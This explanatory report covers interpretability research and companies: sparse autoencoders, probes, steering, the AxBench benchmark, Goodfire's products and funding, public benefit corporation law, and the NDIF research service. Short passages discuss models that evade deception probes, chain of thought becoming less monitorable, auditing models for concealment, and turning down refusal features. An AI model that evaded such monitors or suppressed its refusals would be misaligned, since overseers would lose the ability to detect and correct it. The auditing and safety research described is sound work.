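# Interpretability companies and academic interpretability research: business models, publication and safety

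## Interpretability research and the organisations that do it

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. This work is needed because a training process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of parameters that determine what the network does, and in most cases nobody knows what role a given parameter plays. The branch called mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the actual computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, treats a network as understood when researchers know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

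Interpretability has been a business as well as a research field since 2024. Investors valued Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability, at $1.25 billion in February 2026. University groups, nonprofit laboratories and teams inside the large AI companies work on many of the same problems, often with the same techniques. These organisations can differ in who pays for their work, what they publish and which problems they choose.

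### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A language model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list. These numbers are the model's activations. Take the sentence "Fog hid the Golden Gate Bridge" and a toy model that keeps four numbers per word, where a real one keeps thousands. At the word "Bridge", one of the middle layers might hold this:

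(4.0, 1.3, 3.0, −1.6)

Researchers found early on that many "neurons", the individual positions in such a list, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. This made it hard to read the list one neuron at a time by asking what drives each up or down. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept comes up only rarely. On this view, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than to a single neuron, and a pattern that a person can name is called a feature.

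Suppose the toy model has a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature with the pattern (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and a "fog" feature with the pattern (0, 0.6, 0, −0.8). Five times the first plus twice the second gives (4.0, 1.2, 3.0, −1.6), which matches the list above except for a leftover of 0.1 in the second position. We can now read the list as a lot of bridge and some fog.

Researchers do not know the patterns in advance. The usual way to look for them is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network with two layers. Its first layer (the encoder) converts the activations *a* into a long list of strengths *f*, one for each feature in a large dictionary. Its second layer (the decoder) multiplies each feature's pattern *d* by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *â* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … In a common version, training minimises

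‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. In the example, the strengths are 5 for bridge, 2 for fog and 0 for everything else, so the first term is 0.01 and the second is 7λ. A person or another AI model then looks at the inputs that activate each dictionary entry and proposes a name for it, which is a hypothesis that still has to be tested.

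The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct matters more in practice than in the toy example. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each layer needs its own autoencoder, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good entry for "refusing a harmful request", while ones trained on chat transcripts had one.

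To build a probe, the researcher picks the concept first, collects sentences with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations. A probe for the bridge might learn the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). Applied to the example, it computes 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 5.0, and if the threshold is 2.5, it classifies the bridge as present. Probes take little compute to run, but they detect only the concepts researchers choose to look for, and they rely on correlations. If every training sentence about the bridge also mentioned San Francisco, the probe may have learned to detect the city. Even a correct result doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

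Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Adding ten more units of the bridge pattern turns the list into (12.0, 1.3, 9.0, −1.6), which the remaining layers then process. Anthropic did this to its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the model would not stop talking about the Golden Gate Bridge and worked it into every analogy. Subtracting a pattern suppresses the concept.

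Specialists still disagree about which of these tools to trust. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one main type of layer describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata goes further, arguing that most neurons in modern models are readable as they are. If that holds up, much of the effort spent on dictionaries went into separating concepts that were never badly mixed. For now, anyone who buys an interpretability result, or uses one to judge a model safe, is relying on methods that the field has not settled on.

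### Auditing a model and improving one

Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing a model's internal mechanisms, improving training, and extracting knowledge that a model has and people lack. Most of the later argument about safety depends on two uses of interpretability.

One use of interpretability is auditing, which means examining a finished model's internals for things its outputs do not reveal, such as whether it treats a situation as a test or is concealing something. For several years developers could learn a good deal from a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. The case for auditing has grown stronger as models have changed, because when a model writes down less of its reasoning, an auditor has to get more from its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability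 team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other use is to improve the model, by steering it or shaping its training based on what interpretability finds. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) with training guided by interpretability. Goodfire calls the wider programme intentional design.

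The same reading of a model's internals can be used both to audit the model and to improve it. An auditor can use a deception probe to check whether a model deceives, and a developer can use it as a training signal that penalises deception. However, a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, which would make the probe unreliable as a held-out test. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for a better model and a weaker one to pay for an audit that may turn up something embarrassing. A company that depends on sales is therefore likely to favour improvement, though this is an inference from incentives and needs checking against what companies do.

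### Four kinds of organisation

A venture-backed company raises money from investors, who take shares and expect them to gain value. Eventually it needs customers or a buyer. Goodfire's backers are mostly venture capital firms, but its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* also lists Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. Such companies decide for themselves what to publish, and some publish a lot. In January 2025, for example, Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. A company can also study any model its customers provide, as Goodfire did with a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. It cannot examine the internals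 of a closed model like Claude unless the owner agrees.

University groups live mainly on grants from governments and foundations. They aim to publish papers that other researchers cite and build on, and students need publications to make a career, so they have little reason to keep results secret. They also argue in public. The paper AxBench found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform those simple baselines. Within weeks, an adviser to two of the AxBench researchers had posted a rap song with one verse mocking each side, according to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page on Stanford University's website. University groups are limited by their access to models. They can study open-weight models and small ones they train themselves, but they usually have no way to check what a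 company reports about the inside of a closed model.

Nonprofit laboratories depend on donations and foundation grants, and they judge their work by a public mission. Donors can have their own interests. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 38% of the laboratory's 2025 revenue came from personal donations by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it bars funding that would give a funder editorial control. Nonprofits also mostly study open-weight models, although some negotiate access to closed ones. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work inside OpenAI on terms that let the company request redactions.

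Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, fund in-house teams that can study models whose internals nobody outside the lab can inspect. A team's work counts as a success if the lab can use it, and two of the best-known teams have recently moved further towards such work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and that it chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage. A year later, Lindsey described a similar turn at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks completely towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of that research investigates why Anthropic's own models misbehaved.

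In-house teams publish when their lab allows it, in whatever form suits them. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved tool for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The notes are meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. They came with code and an interactive demonstration that runs on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. Outsiders can therefore try the tool, but they cannot use it on Claude.

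| Kind of organisation | Who pays | What counts as success | Who may see the results | Whose models it can study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed company | Investors, then customers | Sales, a rising valuation, research that leads to products | The customer; the public if the company chooses | Open-weight models and customers' own models |
| University group | Government and foundation grants | Papers that others cite and build on | Everyone, as a rule | Open-weight models and small models it trains itself |
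| Nonprofit laboratory | Donors and foundations, sometimes fees | Progress on a public mission | Everyone, except where an access agreement limits it | Open-weight models, and closed ones by negotiation |
| In-house team at a frontier lab | The lab | Use in the lab's own safety work and models | Colleagues; the public if the lab chooses | The lab's own closed models, and open-weight ones |

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

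A company that wants both outside capital and a declared public purpose can register as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to people other than its shareholders. Goodfire is one, according to its *About Us* page, and so are Anthropic and OpenAI. People cite this status as a reason to trust such companies with safety. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the duties that come with it in Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate.

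Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. The statute attaches no weights to these. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision has met the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. The public benefit provisions create no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public who believes that an AI company has traded safety for revenue cannot sue under them. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At least every two years, the board must report to shareholders on its objectives for the public benefit and its success in meeting them. It need not share the report with anyone else,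 or have an outside body certify it, unless the charter or bylaws require that.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private company short of capital had agreed to a financing that would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the committee of directors that negotiated it. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must get the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot pursue that aim alone because they have to balance it against other interests.

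Under the ruling, an interpretability company's legal form allows its directors to put safety first but does little to make them do so. The board could reject the highest bid because it thought the bidder would misuse the technology. It could also accept that bid after an informed and disinterested discussion, and a shareholder who objected on safety grounds would find the decision very hard to overturn.

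### Researchers who move between them

The four kinds of organisation draw on the same small group of people. Lee Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, an AI start-up, then cofounded Apollo Research, and is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by MATS, which trains safety researchers. While at Apollo, Sharkey led the *Open Problems* review. The other contributors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, and Tom McGrath of Goodfire. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, commissioned the review, and Eric Schmidt later invested in Goodfire.

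McGrath worked on AI safety at DeepMind before cofounding Goodfire, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, and had led a research team there. Goodfire's staff also includes professors on leave from their universities. Researchers from different organisations also write papers together. Arora and Wu, from the Stanford group that produced AxBench, wrote the 2026 paper on neurons with Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, who founded Transluce.

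Sharkey, McGrath and Nick Cammarata, the third well-known example, all ended up at Goodfire. Three careers are too few to show that researchers are generally moving into business, but they make it hard to treat commercial and non-commercial researchers as rival schools with fixed views. Cammarata's views have changed a great deal. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that became a standard example of superposition, and in 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now argues that the field misread the early evidence, and credits the different picture to better tools and more modern models.

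## Goodfire's Ember and the sale of access to model internals

Goodfire, where all three of these researchers now work, grew out of an argument for doing safety research as a business, which its chief executive, Eric Ho, made on the forum LessWrong in December 2023. According to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Ho thought that for-profit organisations could grow much faster than nonprofits and raise money from different sources. He also thought that start-ups that solved short-term safety problems would be well placed to solve long-term ones. In June 2024 Ho founded Goodfire with Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam, a colleague from the recruiting start-up RippleMatch.

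Goodfire first planned to sell debugging tools. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, promised developers a way to see into their models and edit them directly, with less retraining and less trial and error over prompts. The company started with a public service that anyone could rent, then moved to working closely with a few selected partners, and in 2026 added a subscription research agent.

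### The hosted API

On December 23, 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire ran two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on its own servers, and customers' programs sent them text over the internet. Many companies rent out Llama models this way, but Ember added a sparse autoencoder for each model, which let customers see which features a piece of text activated and turn those features up or down.

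Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to find useful features. Customers could search by meaning, or upload two sets of example conversations to get the features that best told them apart. They could also give Auto Steer a short description of the behaviour they wanted, and it would choose both the features and their strengths. Customers could attach conditions as well. One example makes the model funnier whenever it talks like a pirate, and another cuts off the reply if the pirate features rise above 0.75.

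Customers paid by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Contrary Research gives prices of $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, with a cap of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who ran the larger model at that cap for a year would have used about 26 billion tokens and paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to bring in $50 million a year. Goodfire may have raised the cap on request, but these terms were suited to people who wanted to experiment.

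The launch announcement names Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, as an early user, along with Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a start-up that looks for weaknesses in AI models. In one of the few demonstrations it describes, Goodfire sorted financial news by sentiment using only three features ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion") and got 75% right. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how an ordinary classifier would do on the same news. A more ambitious demonstration used steering to defend a model against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests.

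### How feature steering works

Steering replaces the activations *h* at one layer with

*h′* = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is a concept's pattern, also called its direction, and α is a number that sets the strength. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a direction. A sparse autoencoder supplies one for each feature. A simpler method, called difference-in-means, averages the activations over texts that contain the concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.
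2. Run the model on the user's text as far as the chosen layer.
3. Add α*d* to the activations there.
4. Let the remaining layers carry on from the altered numbers and produce the next token, then repeat for the token after that.

Suppose a user writes "Good morning" to a toy model with four activations, and just before the reply they are *h* = (1.0, 2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The direction for "talks like a pirate" is *d* = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). With α = 5, the sum is

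*h′* = (1.0 + 3.0, 2.0 + 0, −1.0 + 0, 0.5 + 4.0) = (4.0, 2.0, −1.0, 4.5)

To keep the arithmetic short, let this be the last layer, so that the model turns these numbers straight into a score for each possible next word. It does so by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Say the weights are (0.5, 1, 0, 0) for "Hello", (0.5, 0, 0, 1) for "Ahoy" and (1, −2, 0, 1) for "Arr". Without steering, "Hello" scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.0 = 2.5, "Ahoy" scores 1.0 and "Arr" scores −2.5. With α = 5 the scores become 4.0, 6.5 and 4.5. The model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives these probabilities:

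| Strength α | "Hello" | "Ahoy" | "Arr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| 20 | under 1% | 8% | 92% |

At a strength of 5, the toy model greets the user as a pirate might. At 20, it nearly always produces "Arr", almost regardless of what the user wrote, because α*d* is now much larger than everything else in *h*. Real models also become incoherent when steered too strongly, while too little steering has no visible effect. The useful range differs from one feature to the next, so Ember needed something like Auto Steer.

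The alternatives to steering are prompting, where the developer writes instructions, and fine-tuning, where the developer trains the model further on examples. Unlike fine-tuning, steering needs no training run and does not change the model's parameters, so a customer can undo it by setting α back to zero. Steering also lets the customer adjust a number instead of rewording a prompt, and it can depend on what is happening inside the model. Goodfire's jailbreak defence, for example, turned up the model's refusal feature when the activations matched a jailbreak pattern. Goodfire reported that this made the model much harder to jailbreak, with no loss of performance or speed and no extra cost.

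A large practical advantage of prompting is that it works on any model, including closed ones whose activations the customer cannot access. Customers therefore have a reason to pay for steering only if it controls the model better than prompting does, or offers something prompting can't.

### AxBench and the case against sparse autoencoders

A month after Ember's launch, a group of mostly Stanford researchers published a test of this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of controlling a model, at two layers each of two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a free collection from Google DeepMind, so *AxBench* did not test Goodfire's own.

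For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from the existing labels for the autoencoder's features and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write texts expressing each one. Most of the rival methods were trained on 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The autoencoder had been trained earlier on unlabelled text, without these examples.

Half of the benchmark measures detection, which is whether a method can tell if a text contains a given concept. The test set included misleading texts that use a related word in another sense. For a concept about finance, one might be a sentence about a river bank.

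The other half of AxBench measures steering. The researchers used each method to add a concept to the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer still addressed the instruction, and whether it read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any grade makes the score zero. A fluent answer that expresses the pirate concept but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2, and scores 0 instead of the 1.33 an ordinary average would give. The researchers chose the best strength for each method on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half, so a strength that happened to suit the first half couldn't inflate the reported score.

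Prompting steered the models best, and fine-tuning came second. Among the methods that act on activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, came close to those two. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from labelled examples and trains it for detection and steering at once. Sparse autoencoders did worse than both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means. In detection, by contrast, methods that read activations took the top places. But the best of these were again simple, such as difference-in-means, and sparse autoencoders were still not competitive.

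This was awkward for a company whose main product was steering with sparse autoencoders. In its defence, the competing methods used labelled examples of each concept, while autoencoders are appealing because they find thousands of concepts without anyone collecting examples. But every concept in the test came from the autoencoder's own list of labels. If turning up a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't produce text about the bridge, either the feature is poor or the label is wrong.

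Later work suggests that labels were a large part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark used labelled data to choose and name the features, and the same kind of autoencoder then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that AxBench uses as a reference. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. The dictionary contained the useful directions, but finding them took supervision, which gives up some of the convenience that made autoencoders attractive. Prompting had beaten every form of fine-tuning in AxBench, so steering that nearly matches LoRA is still less effective than a well-written prompt.

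A customer could still want steering for uses AxBench did not measure, such as a defence that switches on only when the model's internals show signs of a jailbreak. But the evidence favours prompting, which costs nothing extra, for everyday tasks such as making a model adopt a tone or bring up a subject.

### What Rakuten put into production

Goodfire's best-documented commercial result is a system that removes personal information from customers' messages to Rakuten's AI agents before Rakuten processes the messages any further. Customers sometimes include their names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. The system does not use steering. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Goodfire wrote with Rakuten's staff and published in October 2025, describes how it works.

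The filter had to run on every message, so it had to use little compute, and it had to miss as little as possible in both Japanese and English. To protect customers, the developers could not train it on real messages. They had to use invented ones and hope that the filter would also work on real ones.

Goodfire passed each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model only so that its activations could be read. A sparse autoencoder at layer 12 converted each token's activations into the strengths of 32,768 features. A probe then used those strengths to classify the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. For comparison, the team trained probes directly on the raw activations and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to classify the tokens on its own.

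The headline comparison is with prompting. When Goodfire simply asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal information, it reached an F1 score of 51%. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the flagged text really was personal information, and how much of the personal information the method flagged. The probe on the same model's internals reached 96%. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost ten times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. (The version of the story that Goodfire wrote for prospective customers puts the lower figure at 15.)

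These numbers are strong evidence for using probes rather than prompting on a task like this one. They are weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders, because a probe on raw activations saves the same money. The autoencoder's advantage was in generalisation. Probes on its features held up much better than the others when the test moved from invented messages to Rakuten's real ones. That surprised Goodfire, since earlier academic studies had mostly found no benefit from autoencoder features and some had found that they generalised worse. The team suggests several reasons, including a bigger gap between training and real data, a smaller dictionary than most researchers use, and the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 handles less well. In Goodfire's own tests on English alone, the autoencoder gave no advantage.

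Fine-tuning did better than the headline suggests. The small DeBERTa model matched the autoencoder probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when marking at least half of the item was enough. Goodfire reports this and says customers shouldn't use probes for some purposes. It argues that probes are more flexible. Once a company has a model running for this purpose, it can add a probe for another kind of content at almost no cost, whereas a fine-tuned filter needs more training and may get worse at its original task.

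Reading activations was a good way to detect something in both the Rakuten comparison and AxBench, the academic test. Their results differ on whether a sparse autoencoder helps, but the conditions were very different. AxBench is easier to check because Wu and colleagues released their data, code and trained dictionaries, while nobody outside the two companies can rerun the Rakuten comparison on customers' private messages. But only the Rakuten comparison involved real users, and Rakuten put the result into practice. Goodfire calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders by a business to filter what goes into or out of a language model.

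### From the API to partners, and then to Silico

By the time Goodfire worked with Rakuten, the public API was no longer the centre of its business. In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement explaining that Ember had become a general platform for many kinds of AI model, and that the Llama service was an early application of it. In its funding announcement that month, Goodfire described developing Ember "in partnership with customers". Rakuten received a system built for its own agents.

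Goodfire no longer mentioned Ember in its February 2026 funding announcement. It described a "model design environment", a platform that it uses for its own research and shares with customers, and invited a few "design partners" to apply. Goodfire said it would work "deeply and selectively" with teams building frontier systems or systems where mistakes have serious consequences. It said the platform was for scientific discovery and intentional design.

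The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Balsam, reports that research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures. At the API's listed prices, one such project brings in as much revenue as twenty customers using the larger Llama model nonstop for a year. That alone could explain why the company moved away from selling tokens, though Goodfire has not given this as its reason.

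With Silico, its current product, Goodfire is trying to sell the same expertise at a lower price. Silico began as an internal tool. In May 2026 Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invited companies to request early access, and by August the product was on sale. A user gives Silico a research goal. According to AI Engineer's *Goodfire*, the agent then plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that the user can inspect. It can build probes, train sparse autoencoders and trace a behaviour back to the training data. The Cognitive Revolution reports that business customers pay $1,000 a month for each user and that Goodfire planned special prices and grants for safety researchers. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a version that individual researchers can download to a Mac and another that companies can install on their own infrastructure.

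Ember sold anyone with a credit card access to the internals of two models that were already public. Silico is instead for organisations that train or adapt their own models and lets them examine the models they bring.

It is unclear whether outsiders can still buy access to Ember. Goodfire's documentation offered API keys for it in October 2025. A year later, API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in an independent catalogue, still listed the Ember API but described the company as consolidating its work into Silico. The catalogue draws on public documents, so the listing does not prove that the API still works. Goodfire's website had dropped Ember from its menu by September 2026, when it published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026). The menu then offered Silico for language models, life sciences and robotics, with a page of prices. By November, when the site published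 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the menu had only language models, life sciences and a button for talking to the team. Goodfire does not appear to have announced that Ember has closed. It has most likely stopped seeking new customers for the API, whether or not it still serves existing ones.

### Investors' money and customers' money

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds.

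| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors named | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital | Not given |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons | $200 million, according to Contrary Research |
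| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt | $1.25 billion |

According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire's 2025 round was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Contrary Research also counts in-house teams at the large AI companies among the main risks to Goodfire. Anthropic has one of the best-known teams, so it is a potential competitor as well as an investor. The 2026 announcement does not name Anthropic, but its list of investors ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have invested again.

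Goodfire's valuation rose more than sixfold in under ten months, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* suggests that at least one possible buyer later considered a far higher price. These figures don't show what Goodfire earns, and neither the three funding announcements nor Contrary Research's long, favourable profile gives its revenue or number of paying customers.

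The profile offers only weak signs of demand. Contrary Research reports that the number of tokens passing through Ember was nearly tripling every month in 2025, but gives no starting point. Usage that triples monthly grows more than 500,000-fold in a year, so this can only describe a short period of growth from a small base. The profile also cites a market for "explainable AI" worth about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. That category includes many products unrelated to a model's activations, and the forecast reflects investors' hopes more than actual purchases.

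Only a few possible customers are publicly named. Rakuten is the clearest case, because both companies describe a system in daily use. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls the health start-up Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire calls Prima Mente a "partner", and uses the same word for Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. A partner may pay full price, provide data and publicity instead, or pay nothing. Goodfire's public statements don't make clear which, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it depends on sales and how much on investors.

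### What Goodfire released and what it kept

On January 10, 2025, within three weeks of launching Ember, Goodfire made an important part of it, the sparse autoencoders, free to download (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The autoencoder for the 8B model covers only layer 19 and describes the activations at a given token with about 91 features. The one for the 70B model covers only layer 50 and uses about 121. To check that the features were good for steering, Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the steered answers from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as "talk like a pirate" and "melancholy". The announcement does not give the ratings or compare them with the results of prompting, a comparison AxBench made that same month.

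A researcher with the right hardware could therefore do most of what Ember did without paying Goodfire. The company kept the parts that save labour, including the servers, the software that picks features and strengths, and later the model design environment and Silico. Under its *Silico Terms of Use*, Goodfire owns the platform, its methods, probes and diagnostics, and any improvements to them, while customers own their models, their data and the "workflow data", a record of their work on the platform that includes prompts, intermediate outputs and results.

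Goodfire gets a permanent licence to use that record to train and improve the platform, as long as it does not identify the customer or reveal confidential information. Each customer's experiments can therefore improve the product for later customers. If Silico detected signs of deception in a customer's model, the same clause would prevent Goodfire from naming the customer if it published the finding. An individual contract could change that, since order forms override these standard terms.

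Selling access to a model's internals also carries a risk of misuse, because a customer who can turn up a refusal feature to make a model safer can also turn it down and make the model more dangerous. Goodfire addressed this in a statement that McGrath published on the day Ember launched, according to the company's blog index. Goodfire said it had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from the service, and would filter user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could email to request access to the removed features, and Goodfire would decide case by case.

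These limits applied to Ember and could restrict little beyond it. Anyone who can run Llama can find a harmful direction by using difference-in-means on a few dozen examples, without an autoencoder. The filters kept Goodfire from making such misuse easy, which is about as much as a company can do when the models are already public. Silico is different because customers bring models that nobody else can inspect. Its terms forbid unlawful use, resale and reverse engineering, but the listed restrictions do not mention dangerous capabilities.

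The filters also meant that safety researchers had to ask the company for access to the features they would most want to study, such as those for malicious behaviour. They could use the downloadable autoencoders without permission, but only if they could also run the model. For Llama 3.3 70B that takes several high-end graphics processors, which many university groups do not have.

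## The National Deep Inference Fabric and publicly funded access

Universities have dealt with this shortage by sharing processors. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University in Boston $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts large open-weight models on a supercomputer and lets researchers experiment on their internals over the internet for free. David Bau, a computer science professor, leads the project, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The university announced the project in May 2024, more than seven months before Goodfire launched Ember. NSF described the capability it was funding as "currently unavailable in academia".

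*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compared 184 interpretability papers by how well the largest open-weight model in each scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers written since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40%, even though much better open-weight models had been released. The paper attributes this partly to engineering and cost. A model with 530 billion parameters, for example, needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers have to spread it over several machines before they can begin.

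### What the grant pays for

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NSF also funds. In June 2026 NDIF had one machine with eight H200 processors and six machines with four older A40s each. It kept the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 ready for use. It listed Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm", which apparently means they load on request. The H200 machine can hold only one of these two at a time.

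It is unclear how many people use NDIF. In April 2026 NDIF listed 32 papers as research using it, and by June its home page put the number at more than 110. The larger number also covers NNsight, NDIF's open-source programming library, which researchers can run on their own hardware without using the shared service, so use of the service probably did not triple in two months.

Anyone in the world can download NNsight. The publicly funded processors are for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who don't program can use a web application, Workbench.

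In March 2026 NDIF still named an NSF grant as its support, without giving an end date or mentioning a renewal. Goodfire has raised 23 times the original $9 million. This comparison somewhat understates the public contribution because it leaves out Delta's computing capacity. NDIF also lists as a supporter the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that shares computing power and data. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024.

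### How a remote experiment works

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which three neurons reverse the meaning of what a model writes. The researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the", forces the three neurons to a value of 10, and gets a continuation such as "lie" instead of "truth". With NNsight, the core of the experiment takes three lines of Python:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
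    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    answer = model.output.save()
```

The second line picks out a component of one layer, the last token of the prompt (−1) and the three neurons by number. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. NNsight records the indented lines instead of carrying them out. The record is an intervention graph, which lists each operation, the values it takes from the model and the values it puts back. The researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model, not its parameters.
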